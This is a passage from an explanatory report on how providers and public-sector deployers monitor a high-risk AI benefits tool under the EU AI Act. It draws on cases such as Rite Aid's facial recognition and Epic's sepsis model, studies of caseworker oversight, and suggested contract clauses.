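Here bᵢ is the share of applicants in category i in the test data, and aᵢ is their share now. If the new warehouse raises the share of applicants on hourly contracts in one town from 10% to 25%, the index is 0.15 × ln(2.5) + (−0.15) × ln(0.75 ÷ 0.90) ≈ 0.16. By a common rule of thumb, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 is a moderate shift. Across all 40 municipalities, the share rises only from 10% to about 10.4% and the index is almost zero, so the vendor has to calculate the index separately for each municipality.

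A high index means that the old test results may no longer apply, not that the tool is making mistakes. If the recommendations change while the applicants stay the same, the cause is more likely to be in the software.

Some errors do not show up in either chart. If parliament raises the income limit in January and the vendor forgets to update the tool, the same kinds of people apply and the tool recommends refusal as often as before, but more of the refusals are wrong. So the vendor also needs someone to follow changes in the law.

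### Testing each new version against the last

Before each release, the vendor can run the old and new versions on the same applications. Suppose each municipality supplies 50 past applications that a second caseworker has decided afresh, for a total of 2,000. The old version makes 100 errors and the new one makes 80, so accuracy rises from 95% to 96%. But among the 100 applicants with several jobs, errors double from 10 to 20.

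Hacker and colleagues give a starker example of how accuracy can mislead. If less than 1% of transactions are fraudulent, a model that never predicts fraud is more than 99% accurate but useless for detecting fraud.

To check whether the result for people with several jobs could be due to chance, the vendor looks only at files that one version got right and the other got wrong. Suppose the new version gets 12 files wrong that the old one got right, and corrects 2 others. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time. The vendor investigates, finds that the new version counts overtime as regular income, and fixes the error. Errors in this group return to 10, and the total falls to 70.

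The provider should decide in advance which results would stop a release. Otherwise, it will be tempted to explain away a bad result when the launch is close. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft European standard on quality management for AI providers, suggests that providers document numerical limits for test results when they plan changes in advance.

A model can do well in tests before release and still go wrong in use, as Amsterdam found when its corrected model showed bias in the other direction on live applications. For the first month, the vendor can keep the old version running in the background and list every application on which the two versions disagree. If testing had missed the overtime error, the list would contain about 40 extra recommendations to refuse, too few to noticeably change the overall refusal rate, but anyone reading the list would soon notice that these applicants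 all have several jobs.

### Connected systems and suppliers

Article 72 requires the provider to analyse, where relevant, how its system interacts with other AI systems. Recital 155, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, adds other devices and software. Suppose a municipality buys a separate fraud detection system that treats a request for extra proof as a warning sign and opens a check. The housing tool then treats the open check as evidence that the file is incomplete and requests more proof. Each system passes its own tests, but together they can delay an application for months. The housing tool's vendor could detect this by comparing waiting times in municipalities with and without the fraud detection system, if it knows which municipalities use it.

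The provider may also depend on a supplier whose changes it can't see. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, examined this problem with a bank's developers and compliance staff. They studied a recruitment system that uses another company's general-purpose model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up shortlists. They turned Articles 9 to 15 of the Act into questions for the system's provider, then looked at what information the provider would need from the model's maker.

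One study concluded that missing information can prevent the provider from gathering evidence of compliance before release and during use. The deployer may then struggle to oversee the system. The study did not measure how often this happens and left quantitative evaluation to later work.

The housing vendor can partly protect itself by running the same 200 invented applications every week. If an answer changes and the vendor has not released an update, a supplier has probably changed something. This detects only changes that affect the situations in those applications.

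### How an update can invalidate a FRIA

An update can make a municipality's FRIA wrong even if the tool becomes more accurate. In the earlier example, the risk to the right to an effective remedy fell from very high to medium partly because the vendor displayed the facts behind each recommendation. Suppose version 4.2 moves those facts to a second screen. Busy caseworkers don't open it, and the letters to refused applicants become vague again. The municipality may now be running a level of risk it had decided not to accept, while its FRIA still rates the risk as medium.

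The municipality can't update its FRIA if nobody tells it about the change. The vendor's engineers may see no reason to mention a new screen layout, because they have not read the FRIA. Each municipality should give the vendor a list of the FRIA entries that depend on how the tool works, and the vendor should check every update against it.

Colorado's new law expressly requires developers to give notice of material updates. The AI Act requires the instructions for use to describe changes that the provider planned from the start, but it does not expressly require a notice for every later update. The draft quality standard does not either. It only recommends that providers explain how they will inform users of changes planned in advance. Providers and deployers should therefore agree on what a notice must contain.

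| Item | Entry for version 4.2 |
|---|---|
| Version and dates | Replaces 4.1 on 1 March 2028; 4.1 remains available until 31 May |
| What changed and why | New document reader, because 4.1 misread faint scans; reasons now on a second screen |
| Results against the last version | Errors in 2,000 checked files fall from 100 to 70; unchanged at 10 for people with several jobs |
| Groups with worse or unknown results | Names from another alphabet: extra proof in 4 of 50 invented applications, previously 3; seasonal farm workers not tested |
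| FRIA entries to review | Effective remedy, because of the second screen |
| Effect on indicators | Requests for extra proof should fall by about 2 points, so municipalities need a new baseline |
| What the municipality should do | Read 30 trial letters before switching |
| How to go back | Steps for returning to 4.1, and a person to call |

The row on indicators is easy to forget, but without it a municipality might take the fall in requests as proof that its own measures work. Thirty days' notice of planned changes would give municipalities time to repeat their tests. Urgent security repairs can't wait that long, so the provider should send notice with the update.

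### What the vendor cannot see

Most of these checks show that something has changed, but not whether a family wrongly lost its benefit. To find that out, the vendor needs data on outcomes, which the municipalities hold. If only 10 of the 40 municipalities send the vendor their successful appeals, and the vendor keeps the same rate of false alarms, its chance of noticing the overtime error in a given month falls from 70% to 24%. Those 10 may also be the best-run offices, where caseworkers catch more of the tool's mistakes.

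The vendor usually has no data on ethnic origin either. Guessing it from names would be inaccurate and would probably count as processing sensitive data.

Article 72 gives the vendor no right to inspect municipal files. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to tell the provider without undue delay when they have reason to think that the system presents a risk, and immediately when they identify a serious incident. Both duties begin only once the deployer has noticed something, and no single municipality would notice the overtime error. The vendor therefore needs a contract that gives it regular data even when nobody suspects a problem.

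### Whether technical standards fill the gaps

European standards turn the Act's general requirements into technical specifications. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that follows a standard referenced in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. An authority that disagrees has to prove that the provider does not meet them.

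| Subject | Standard | Latest recorded status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286:2026 | Published in July 2026, referenced in the Official Journal in October |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft open to comment, May 2026 |
| Logging, European | prEN 18229-1 | Draft open to comment, May 2026 |
| Logging, international | ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft, June 2026 |

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes EN 18286, a quality management standard, as the first standard published to support the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert dates the standard's entry into force to 14 October 2026. The European Commission explicitly asked for the standard to cover processes for post-market monitoring. A vendor can't rely instead on certification under the older international standard ISO/IEC 42001, because that standard's goals and definitions don't match those of the Act.

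The October 2025 draft goes further than Article 72, though the published text may differ. It requires providers to use indicators to track whether their measures against risks work, and to draw on feedback from affected people. Providers must also define what counts as a failure, which may be a single event, a series of events or a gradual shift.

Under the draft, a provider that can't detect faults without the deployer must put suitable monitoring requirements in the instructions for use where this is necessary to reduce risk. Article 26 requires deployers to base their monitoring on those instructions, so the vendor could use them to oblige all 40 municipalities to count successful appeals. But the monitoring will be weak if the vendor's requirements are, and the instructions could not guarantee that the municipalities send the counts back.

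CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) covers fundamental rights and requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it does not specify acceptable levels. One provider could therefore accept ten wrongful refusals in 100 and another only two, as long as each has justified its criteria.

The logging draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has separate clauses on events for post-market monitoring and events that help deployers monitor. Smith noted in June that neither this draft nor its international counterpart was final (*Two standards, one architecture*, 2026). Even complete logs would record that the tool recommended a refusal, but not that the applicant won an appeal four months later.

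The presumption of conformity gives the people who write these standards considerable influence over how the Act works in practice. Experts join the drafting committee through their national standards bodies, and a large software company can send experts more easily than a welfare office or a tenants' advice centre can. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness in the process.

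## What the deployer monitors

The vendor can see that a new version of the housing tool behaves differently, but only a municipality can find out whether its caseworkers noticed the change and what happened to the applicants. Article 26 of the AI Act sets out the municipality's monitoring duties but lets it decide how to organise its staff for human oversight.

### A municipality's routine

A municipality with 200 decisions a month could monitor the tool as follows. The hours are invented.

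| What it checks | How | How often | Named in | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A clerk compares 20 files with what the tool read from them | Monthly | Instructions | 3 |
| Logs | Someone retrieves five old recommendations and the versions that produced them | Quarterly | Instructions | 1 |
| Decisions | A second caseworker decides 20 files afresh | Monthly | FRIA | 15 |
| Overrides | The team leader counts changed recommendations, with reasons | Monthly | Instructions | 1 |
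| Attention | Caseworkers receive 10 invented files with wrong recommendations | Twice a year | FRIA | 2 |
| Outcomes | The quality officer compares waits, abandoned claims and successful objections by group | Quarterly | FRIA | 4 |

Under Article 26, the municipality is responsible for input data only to the extent that it controls them. It controls the scanner and what its clerks type, but not what landlords write in leases. If a new scanner cuts off the right edge of payslips, a clerk who compares 20 files will probably notice in the first month. The vendor sees only an unexplained rise in requests for extra proof.

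The deployer must keep any logs it controls for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it, unless other law provides otherwise. For benefit decisions, six months is often too short. Suppose the municipality refuses an application in January and a court hears the case in November. If the municipality deleted the logs in July, nobody can establish which version of the tool made the recommendation or whether it misread a payslip. The municipality could keep the logs of refusals until the decision is final and delete the others earlier, since data protection law limits how long it may store them. If the tool runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor may control the logs, so the municipality needs a contractual right to copies.

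The quality officer draws 10 of the 20 files for review each month at random and the other 10 from hourly workers, the group for which the vendor supplied no accuracy figures. At that rate, the office needs ten months to review 100 hourly workers' files. The office also has to track what happens after a request for extra proof, because a family that gives up is never refused and would not appear in the approval rate.

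### Risks that the instructions leave out

Article 26(5) has the deployer monitor the system on the basis of the vendor's instructions, which may not mention waiting times or abandoned claims. Half the rows in the table therefore come from the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA).

Other rules, including the duty to act on a suspected risk, still cover the risks that the instructions omit. Article 26(3) preserves deployers' duties under other laws, so following the instructions is no defence against a claim of indirect discrimination. The GDPR also requires an organisation to review its DPIA where necessary, at least when the risk changes, but an organisation that collects no figures will seldom notice such a change.

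The FRIA can make monitoring such a risk routine. If a municipality has told the regulator that it will suspend the tool when applicants with foreign names wait longer, it would struggle to justify never measuring the waits. The municipality can also ask the vendor to add the missing checks to the instructions, which would then bind all 40 municipalities, including those that overlooked the problem in their own FRIAs. A vendor may resist, since each added check would alert buyers to a possible fault.

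### Why caseworkers can miss what the tool gets wrong

Caseworkers' corrections are supposed to protect applicants, and they also provide data on the tool's errors. These data are reliable only to the extent that caseworkers can recognise bad advice.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this ability in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they chose how much borrowed money to return. They then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans less so. The "fair" models left out both.

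Acting as an employer or a lender, each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times and earned more if a chosen applicant had performed well. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 saw a fair model's recommendations and 477 saw a generic model's. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

Gaudeul and colleagues reported that the professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases. Random choices would have matched the advice about half the time, so the professionals were far from following it blindly. But despite the warning, they followed discriminatory advice as often as fair advice. An employer that tracked only overrides would have recorded a rate of about 45% for both kinds of model, and could not have told from it that one of them discriminated.

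The fair models reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality. German and Italian participants tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and could act on that preference by overriding a fair recommendation. The 13 participants in follow-up interviews and workshops put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and asked for better guidance on when to override. The task was artificial and the stakes were a few euros, so the size of these effects may not carry over to a welfare office. In its summary of the study, the European Commission (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

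Other studies found much more or much less deference. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people advised by a race-biased AI chose its favoured candidates up to 90% of the time, whereas people without AI chose from all groups equally. *Man and machine* (2026), which covers research on courts, cites several studies in which people often overrode AI recommendations, and a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice. It also cites a review that rated the overall evidence as weak because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. These percentages measure different things, and none predicts what caseworkers in a particular town will do.

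Human oversight also depends on operators' working conditions. In a TechDispatch briefing on the subject, the European Data Protection Supervisor (2025), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, says people often wrongly assume that operators have the authority to decide and suitable means of overriding the system. If a caseworker needs a manager's signature to depart from a recommendation but not to accept it, some errors will go through because correcting them takes too long.

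### How to read a very low override rate

*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), a study of six state and county systems, uses the rate at which reviewers reject recommendations to judge whether human oversight is nominal. This rate is a sensible first sign, but offices with the same rate can differ greatly. Each row of the table shows a month with 200 recommendations.

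| Office | Wrong recommendations | Errors caught | Correct recommendations overturned | Overrides | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful staff | 10 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Staff who distrust the tool | 10 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Staff who confirm almost everything | 10 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Careful staff, better tool | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

An override rate of 1%, or two in 200, may therefore be a good or a bad sign, depending on how often the second caseworker finds the tool wrong. If the tool is wrong in 5% of cases and staff override only 1%, they accept a wrong recommendation in at least 4% of cases.

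Caseworkers could realistically come to distrust the system. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes research on "algorithm aversion", in which people discount a system's forecasts after seeing it make mistakes, even if it still does better than the human alternative. A target for overrides could have a similar effect, because caseworkers whose manager demands eight a month can meet the target by overturning correct recommendations.

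To test caseworkers' attention directly, the municipality enters 10 invented applications, and the vendor arranges for the tool to give a wrong recommendation on each. Staff know that such tests take place but not which files are invented, and the system blocks any resulting letter or payment. Ten files are enough for even a small office to detect failing oversight. If caseworkers normally catch 80% of errors, there is only about a 3% chance that they would catch five or fewer of the 10. If they have slipped to 20%, that chance rises to 99%.

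The municipality should also record the direction of each override, the reason for it and the group concerned. These records would show, for example, if caseworkers turned 6 of every 100 recommended approvals into refusals for minority applicants, but only 2 of every 100 for everyone else. The total number of overrides might still look normal, and the tool's recommendations might show no bias. The reasons can also reveal what information the tool lacks. *Man and machine* cites a study in which some judges outperformed the algorithm, apparently by using information it did not have, such as a pretrial officer's recommendation.

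### What Rite Aid did not record

The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters, and its staff were supposed to judge each match before acting. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2023), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged in its complaint that the company knew little about the results. Rite Aid settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

Two vendors supplied the technology. In its contract, the first disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification, and Rite Aid asked neither vendor for accuracy tests. Rite Aid ran a pilot in a few stores without measuring how often the matches were wrong. Its first system could not record what happened after an alert. The second could, and company policy required staff to record every outcome, but between December 2019 and July 2020 they recorded no outcome for about two thirds of alerts.

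A partial record like this can leave the true share of bad matches very uncertain. If employees record a third of alerts and mark half of those as bad matches, the true share could be anywhere from 17% to 83%, depending on the alerts they didn't record.

Rite Aid could have found many errors without help from its staff. Over the same months, the system produced more than 5,000 alerts in stores over 100 miles from the store that had added the person to the database. One image added in the Bronx led to more than 1,000 alerts, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. A simple rule on time and distance would have exposed such matches. A welfare office could similarly count how often the housing tool requests a document already in the file.

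The company also had standards for its input images, but regularly added blurry or badly lit ones. It did not check whether accuracy varied by race or gender, although alerts in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group were significantly more likely to have low confidence scores. The alerts generally did not show those scores to the employees who had to judge the match. According to the FTC, employees acting on a false match stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

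The settlement banned Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. Progressive Grocer reported that the order also required Rite Aid to have safeguards for any automated system that uses biometric information to track customers or flag them as security risks, and to stop using such a system if it could not control the risks. The vendors had disclaimed responsibility for errors, but Rite Aid was still accountable for how it used their products.

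### Epic's sepsis model and the value of local checks

Rite Aid had no accuracy figures from its vendors. Hospitals had such figures for a model from the US health records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but the model did not match them at every hospital. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

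In 2021 a University of Michigan team published a test of the model on 38,455 of its own hospital's cases and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the threshold the team examined, the model flagged 33% of cases with sepsis, and only 12% of its flags were right. By those figures, it missed about 1,700 of 2,540 sepsis cases and raised about 6,100 false alarms.

Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported that Epic disputed the study. Much of the disagreement concerned what counted as sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong but considered its definition, based on billing codes, imprecise and not clinically meaningful. A municipality should likewise ask its vendor what a tool's accuracy is measured against, because a tool that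 is "95% accurate" at predicting caseworkers' past decisions may be reproducing their mistakes.

Later tests supported the Michigan result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the model and obtained an AUROC of 0.65. Individual hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so a hospital could have inferred little about the model's performance on its own patients, even from a good average elsewhere.

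Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 that addressed earlier criticisms and let hospitals tune the model on their own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems while the old version ran silently. The new version did better in all four, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

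It still raised many false alarms. When the researchers set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. The score needed to catch that share also varied, from 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If the Michigan hospital had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed many more sepsis cases. The four systems combined only their results, without sharing patient data.

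Corrections spread slowly even after such evidence appears. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### How many hospitals test on their own patients

A 2025 *Health Affairs* study led by Paige Nong examined how common such local checks are. Of more than 2,400 US hospitals surveyed in 2023, 65% used predictive models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Of the hospitals that used them, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias.

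*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports newer results from the American Hospital Association's survey. It separates hospitals that checked all or most of their models from those that checked only some.

| Hospitals using predictive AI that reported | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Checking all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
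| Checking at least some for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Checking all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Checking at least some for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Monitoring all or most models after launch | Not asked | 58% |
| Monitoring at least some after launch | Not asked | 79% |

The *Health Affairs* figures closely match the 2023 rows for all or most models, so comparing its 44% for bias with the newer 74% would greatly exaggerate the progress. On the stricter measure, checks for bias rose by 13 percentage points in a year, which is still a real improvement.

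These numbers probably overstate how much hospitals monitor. Only about half of the hospitals invited in 2024 responded, and the survey relied on their own accounts. Twenty-one percent of hospitals did not know whether anyone had checked for bias. A hospital can also answer yes whether it ran one test years ago or tests every month. *CCM and KLAS Research Report* (Pennic, 2026) describes a different survey, in which 93% of health systems used AI but fewer than half had a dedicated data environment for testing it.

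### Small deployers and shared services

The University of Minnesota reported that hospitals with more money and technical staff were more likely to test their models, while those with fewer resources often bought models "off the shelf" that may not suit local patients. Hospitals with fewer resources were therefore less likely to find out whether a model worked for their patients.

Small companies and welfare offices face a similar problem. Abhishek Sharma, a consultant who assessed about a dozen organisations' readiness for the AI Act, found that many assumed the vendor's documents would cover them. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes organisations that had a retention policy but could not show that it covered their AI systems, or that anyone knew how to retrieve the logs. Others offered an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. A consultant who sells such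 assessments has an interest in finding gaps, and a dozen clients are not a representative sample. Sharma still sensibly advises small teams to list their AI systems first, then record why each is or is not high-risk, name the people who oversee the riskiest ones, and test the monitoring, logs and escalation last.

The monitoring routine for the housing tool takes 26 hours a month. If the tool saves 10 minutes per application, the municipality saves about 33 hours a month and spends most of them on monitoring. This is a fair objection to the routine, but it may also be a reason for a small office not to buy the tool.

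Deployers that share monitoring can each do less work and detect problems sooner. Suppose five neighbouring municipalities set up a joint monitoring unit. Each reviews 10 files a month instead of 20, half of them from hourly workers, and the unit compares the outcomes for all five. The work falls to about 16 hours per municipality. Together they review 100 hourly workers' files in four months, whereas one office alone needed ten months. They also have 50 minority applicants a month between them, so they can detect a ten-point gap in approval rates in four months instead of 20. Caseworkers can review files from another town, which makes it easier to criticise a decision.

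US health care already has shared services of this kind. In August 2026, the nonprofit ECRI began accepting reports of AI errors through its network for reporting safety problems (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). In November, it announced it would work with the US Food and Drug Administration to track how AI medical devices perform in hospitals. Its head, Marcus Schabacker, advised hospitals that buy such devices to decide how they would notice a malfunction and who would have the authority to switch the device off (Health Data Management, 2026, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*).

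Even with a shared unit, each municipality remains a deployer with its own duties under Article 26 and needs someone on site with the authority to stop using the tool. If the comparison uses data on ethnic origin under Article 4a, the municipalities should send the unit only anonymous totals. The vendor should not run the unit, even for free, because it would be judging its own product. The vendor could help pay for the unit, provided that the municipalities choose the staff and decide what to publish.

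## Passing information between provider and deployer

The vendor often cannot find a fault in the housing tool without a municipality's files, and a municipality that finds one usually cannot repair it. The number of people harmed depends largely on how quickly the municipality reports the fault and how quickly the vendor delivers a correction to all 40 offices.

### From a suspected fault to a correction

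Suppose version 4.3 of the tool stops reading the second page of some leases, treats the rent as unproven and recommends refusal. Ideally, information would pass between the provider and the deployer as follows.

1. Before the update, the vendor sends every municipality the instructions, the known limits and a notice of what has changed.
2. Caseworkers override some of the wrong recommendations and record why. Each municipality sends the vendor weekly totals of overrides and monthly totals of complaints and successful objections. A caseworker who suspects a fault reports it at once, with the version number and an example without the applicant's name.
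3. The vendor compares the reports from all the municipalities and tries to reproduce the fault with invented leases.
4. Once it succeeds, it warns all 40 municipalities, including those that reported nothing. It recommends an interim measure, such as deciding applications with long leases without the tool.
5. The vendor corrects its estimate of the risk, repairs and tests the tool, and sends a new notice.
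6. Each municipality installs the new version, rechecks its FRIA, reopens the wrongful refusals and tells the vendor whether its figures have returned to normal.

Without that last message, the vendor knows only that the correction passed its own tests. The link between steps 3 and 5 is also easy to neglect. Punzi and colleagues suggest asking providers how monitoring results reach their risk management and trigger corrective action, and how they use deployers' feedback. A good answer says who must act and what prompts them to. For example, the head of product safety might have to open an investigation when two municipalities report the same fault.

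### What the AI Act leaves open

The Act does not guarantee that the municipalities will send their monthly totals. Article 26 requires deployers to inform providers "where relevant" and "in accordance with Article 72", which mentions only data that "may be provided by deployers". Each article leaves the details to the other, and neither specifies which data to send, how often, or how soon the provider must reply.

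Article 25 of the Act, in the text reproduced by Eduverse, requires a written agreement between a provider and its suppliers, but not between a provider and its deployers. It also allows the AI Office to recommend model terms for the supplier agreements.

Official guidance may eventually clarify "where relevant". *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 dealt only with which systems are high-risk, and that guidance on the duties was still to follow. The loose wording spares a deployer with a simple, low-volume system from sending tables every month, but the parties need something more definite for a tool that affects 8,000 applicants a month.

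### How delay adds to the harm

Suppose the lease fault leads the municipalities to wrongly refuse 2% of applicants, or 160 people a month. If the correction takes six months instead of one, the fault harms 960 people instead of 160. The table shows how that time might be spent.

| Stage | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Municipalities notice the fault and report it | 75 days | 10 days |
| Vendor finds the cause | 45 days | 7 days |
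| Vendor corrects and tests the tool | 30 days | 10 days |
| All municipalities install the new version | 30 days | 3 days |
| Total | 180 days | 30 days |
| People wrongly refused | 960 | 160 |

The vendor can notice the fault within ten days only if it works from overrides and individual reports, because most appeals take months. If a fault begins at a random time, the next quarterly report is on average 45 days away, while the next monthly report is only 15 days away. If the fault affects 160 people a month, those 30 extra days mean that it affects 160 more people before the next report.

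Municipalities can stop the harm before the correction is ready. If the vendor warns them all as soon as it finds the cause, and they then decide the affected cases without the tool, the slow process harms 640 people instead of 960 and the fast one about 90 instead of 160. If ten municipalities install the correction two months late and keep using the faulty version until then, they wrongly refuse another 80 people. Such delays are realistic, since more than 100 health care organisations were still using Epic's original sepsis model three years after its replacement appeared.

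A slow process also makes it harder to find the people already harmed. If a correction takes six months, a municipality that keeps logs for only the six-month minimum will start deleting the earliest affected records just as the correction arrives. It should therefore stop deleting relevant logs as soon as anyone reports a suspected fault.

### Medical devices as a test of shared reporting

The United States has long required both the makers and the users of medical devices to report harm. Its rules are more specific than Articles 26 and 72 about who must tell whom.

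| Who reports | What | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
| Hospitals and other user facilities | Deaths | The FDA and the manufacturer |
| Hospitals and other user facilities | Serious injuries | The manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown |
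| Importers | Deaths and serious injuries | The FDA and the manufacturer |
| Importers | Malfunctions | The manufacturer |

Manufacturers normally have 30 days to report, or five working days if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* explains that health professionals and patients may also report voluntarily. But a hospital does not have to report a malfunction that has not hurt anyone, so the manufacturer may not learn of it until someone is injured.

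*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2025) examines how well this system works for AI. It covers 823 AI devices that the FDA cleared from 2010 to 2023 and 943 reports from the agency's public database.

Babic and colleagues attribute more than 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. The first figure does not fit their breakdown by product type, in which the four types with the most reports account for 776 of the 943 reports, or 82%. Even so, two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, account for 594 reports, or 63%. These products are not necessarily the most dangerous, because their makers may have reported more diligently. The database also does not show how often people used each device, so nobody can calculate a rate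 of harm from it.

Many reports lacked basic details, and reports on AI devices lacked them more often than reports on devices in general.

| Missing detail | AI devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The counts in the second row, 610 of 943, come to 65% rather than 73%, but 65% is still much higher than the figure for devices in general. Manufacturers could not always get the missing information afterwards. The maker of the glucose monitor recorded that one user refused to troubleshoot with its staff, and another report describes several attempts to contact a user who never replied.

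The categories were unreliable too. The database contains two reports classified as deaths, but the information did not link either death to the device. In another case, a heart analysis wrongly gave a patient a negative result. The company filed the case as an injury, but after investigating, it attributed the error to an analyst and not the software.

Even complete reports would miss some faults. Suppose a device gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, and only 30 have it. The device is badly wrong, but no single patient's result proves it, because a patient with an 80% chance of having the disease may still be healthy. Babic and colleagues therefore suggest that manufacturers send the FDA quarterly updates on significant changes to the training data and to the conditions in which people use the device. They also want manufacturers to check whether similar patients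 get similar results.

Late reporting is also a problem outside AI. A study in *The BMJ* covered more than 4.4 million medical device reports from September 2019 to December 2022. Manufacturers filed 13.6% of them late, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late*, and nearly a third were either late or lacked valid dates. HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* (2025) adds that 9.1% arrived after more than 180 days, although a small number of manufacturers accounted for most of the late reports. A legal deadline therefore seems to work for most companies, but a few can still delay many reports by half a year.

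An editorial on the study, quoted in BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025), called for active surveillance using data from routine health care. The equivalent for the housing tool is for every municipality to send data regularly, whether or not anyone suspects a fault. Individual reports are still useful because a caseworker can describe the lease that the tool misread, a detail that monthly totals leave out.

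### What the contract must add

Public buyers can start from the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025). The clauses are a working document, not an official Commission position, and buyers attach them to a fuller contract. The Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* page also offers a lighter version for other AI systems and a commentary. Private organisations can use the clauses too, according to Cooley's *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU*.

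The clauses deal mostly with what the supplier owes the buyer. The right-hand column suggests additions for the housing tool, with invented deadlines.

| Subject | Model clauses | Addition for the housing tool |
|---|---|---|
| Data from the municipality | Information for risk management, if the supplier asks and it is not confidential | Totals by version and group: recommendations, overrides with reasons, requests for proof, waiting times, complaints, successful objections |
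| Frequency | Not specified | Overrides weekly, other totals monthly, suspected faults within one working day |
| Response | Supplier must correct the system immediately if it has reason to think it breaches the clauses | Reply in two working days, first findings in seven days, warning to all municipalities within a day of confirming a fault |
| Changes | Updated documents at least with every substantial modification | Notice of every change to the model, rules or screens, normally 30 days ahead |
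| Logs | Real-time access as an option; handover when the contract ends | Access on request at any time; no deletion while a suspected fault is open |
| Audit | Once a calendar year, or in relation to a substantial modification | An extra audit after a missed deadline; one joint audit for all 40 municipalities |
| Confidentiality and reuse | Supplier may use the buyer's data sets only to perform the contract, unless an annex allows more | Permission to combine totals from all municipalities for monitoring, but not for marketing or other products |
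| FRIA | Help on request, as an option | Mandatory help, and a list of the entries that each update may affect |

The clause on information from the buyer is the weakest for monitoring. The vendor has to ask for the information but may not know there is anything to ask about. The exception for confidential information could also cover almost everything in a welfare file. If the contract lists the totals that each municipality must send, the parties don't have to argue about confidentiality every month.

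The clause on updated documents has a similar gap, because moving the reasons for a recommendation to a second screen, as version 4.2 did, might not count as a substantial modification. The supplier must also pass on each new version of its risk documentation without delay, but this helps only if the supplier realises that the new screen affects a risk.

The limit on reuse protects applicants, but it could make it harder to pool monitoring data from different municipalities. The limit applies to data sets used to develop the system, so if the vendor uses monitoring data to improve the tool, a strict reading might allow it to use one municipality's data only for that municipality's contract. The annex on data sets is the place to permit joint monitoring.

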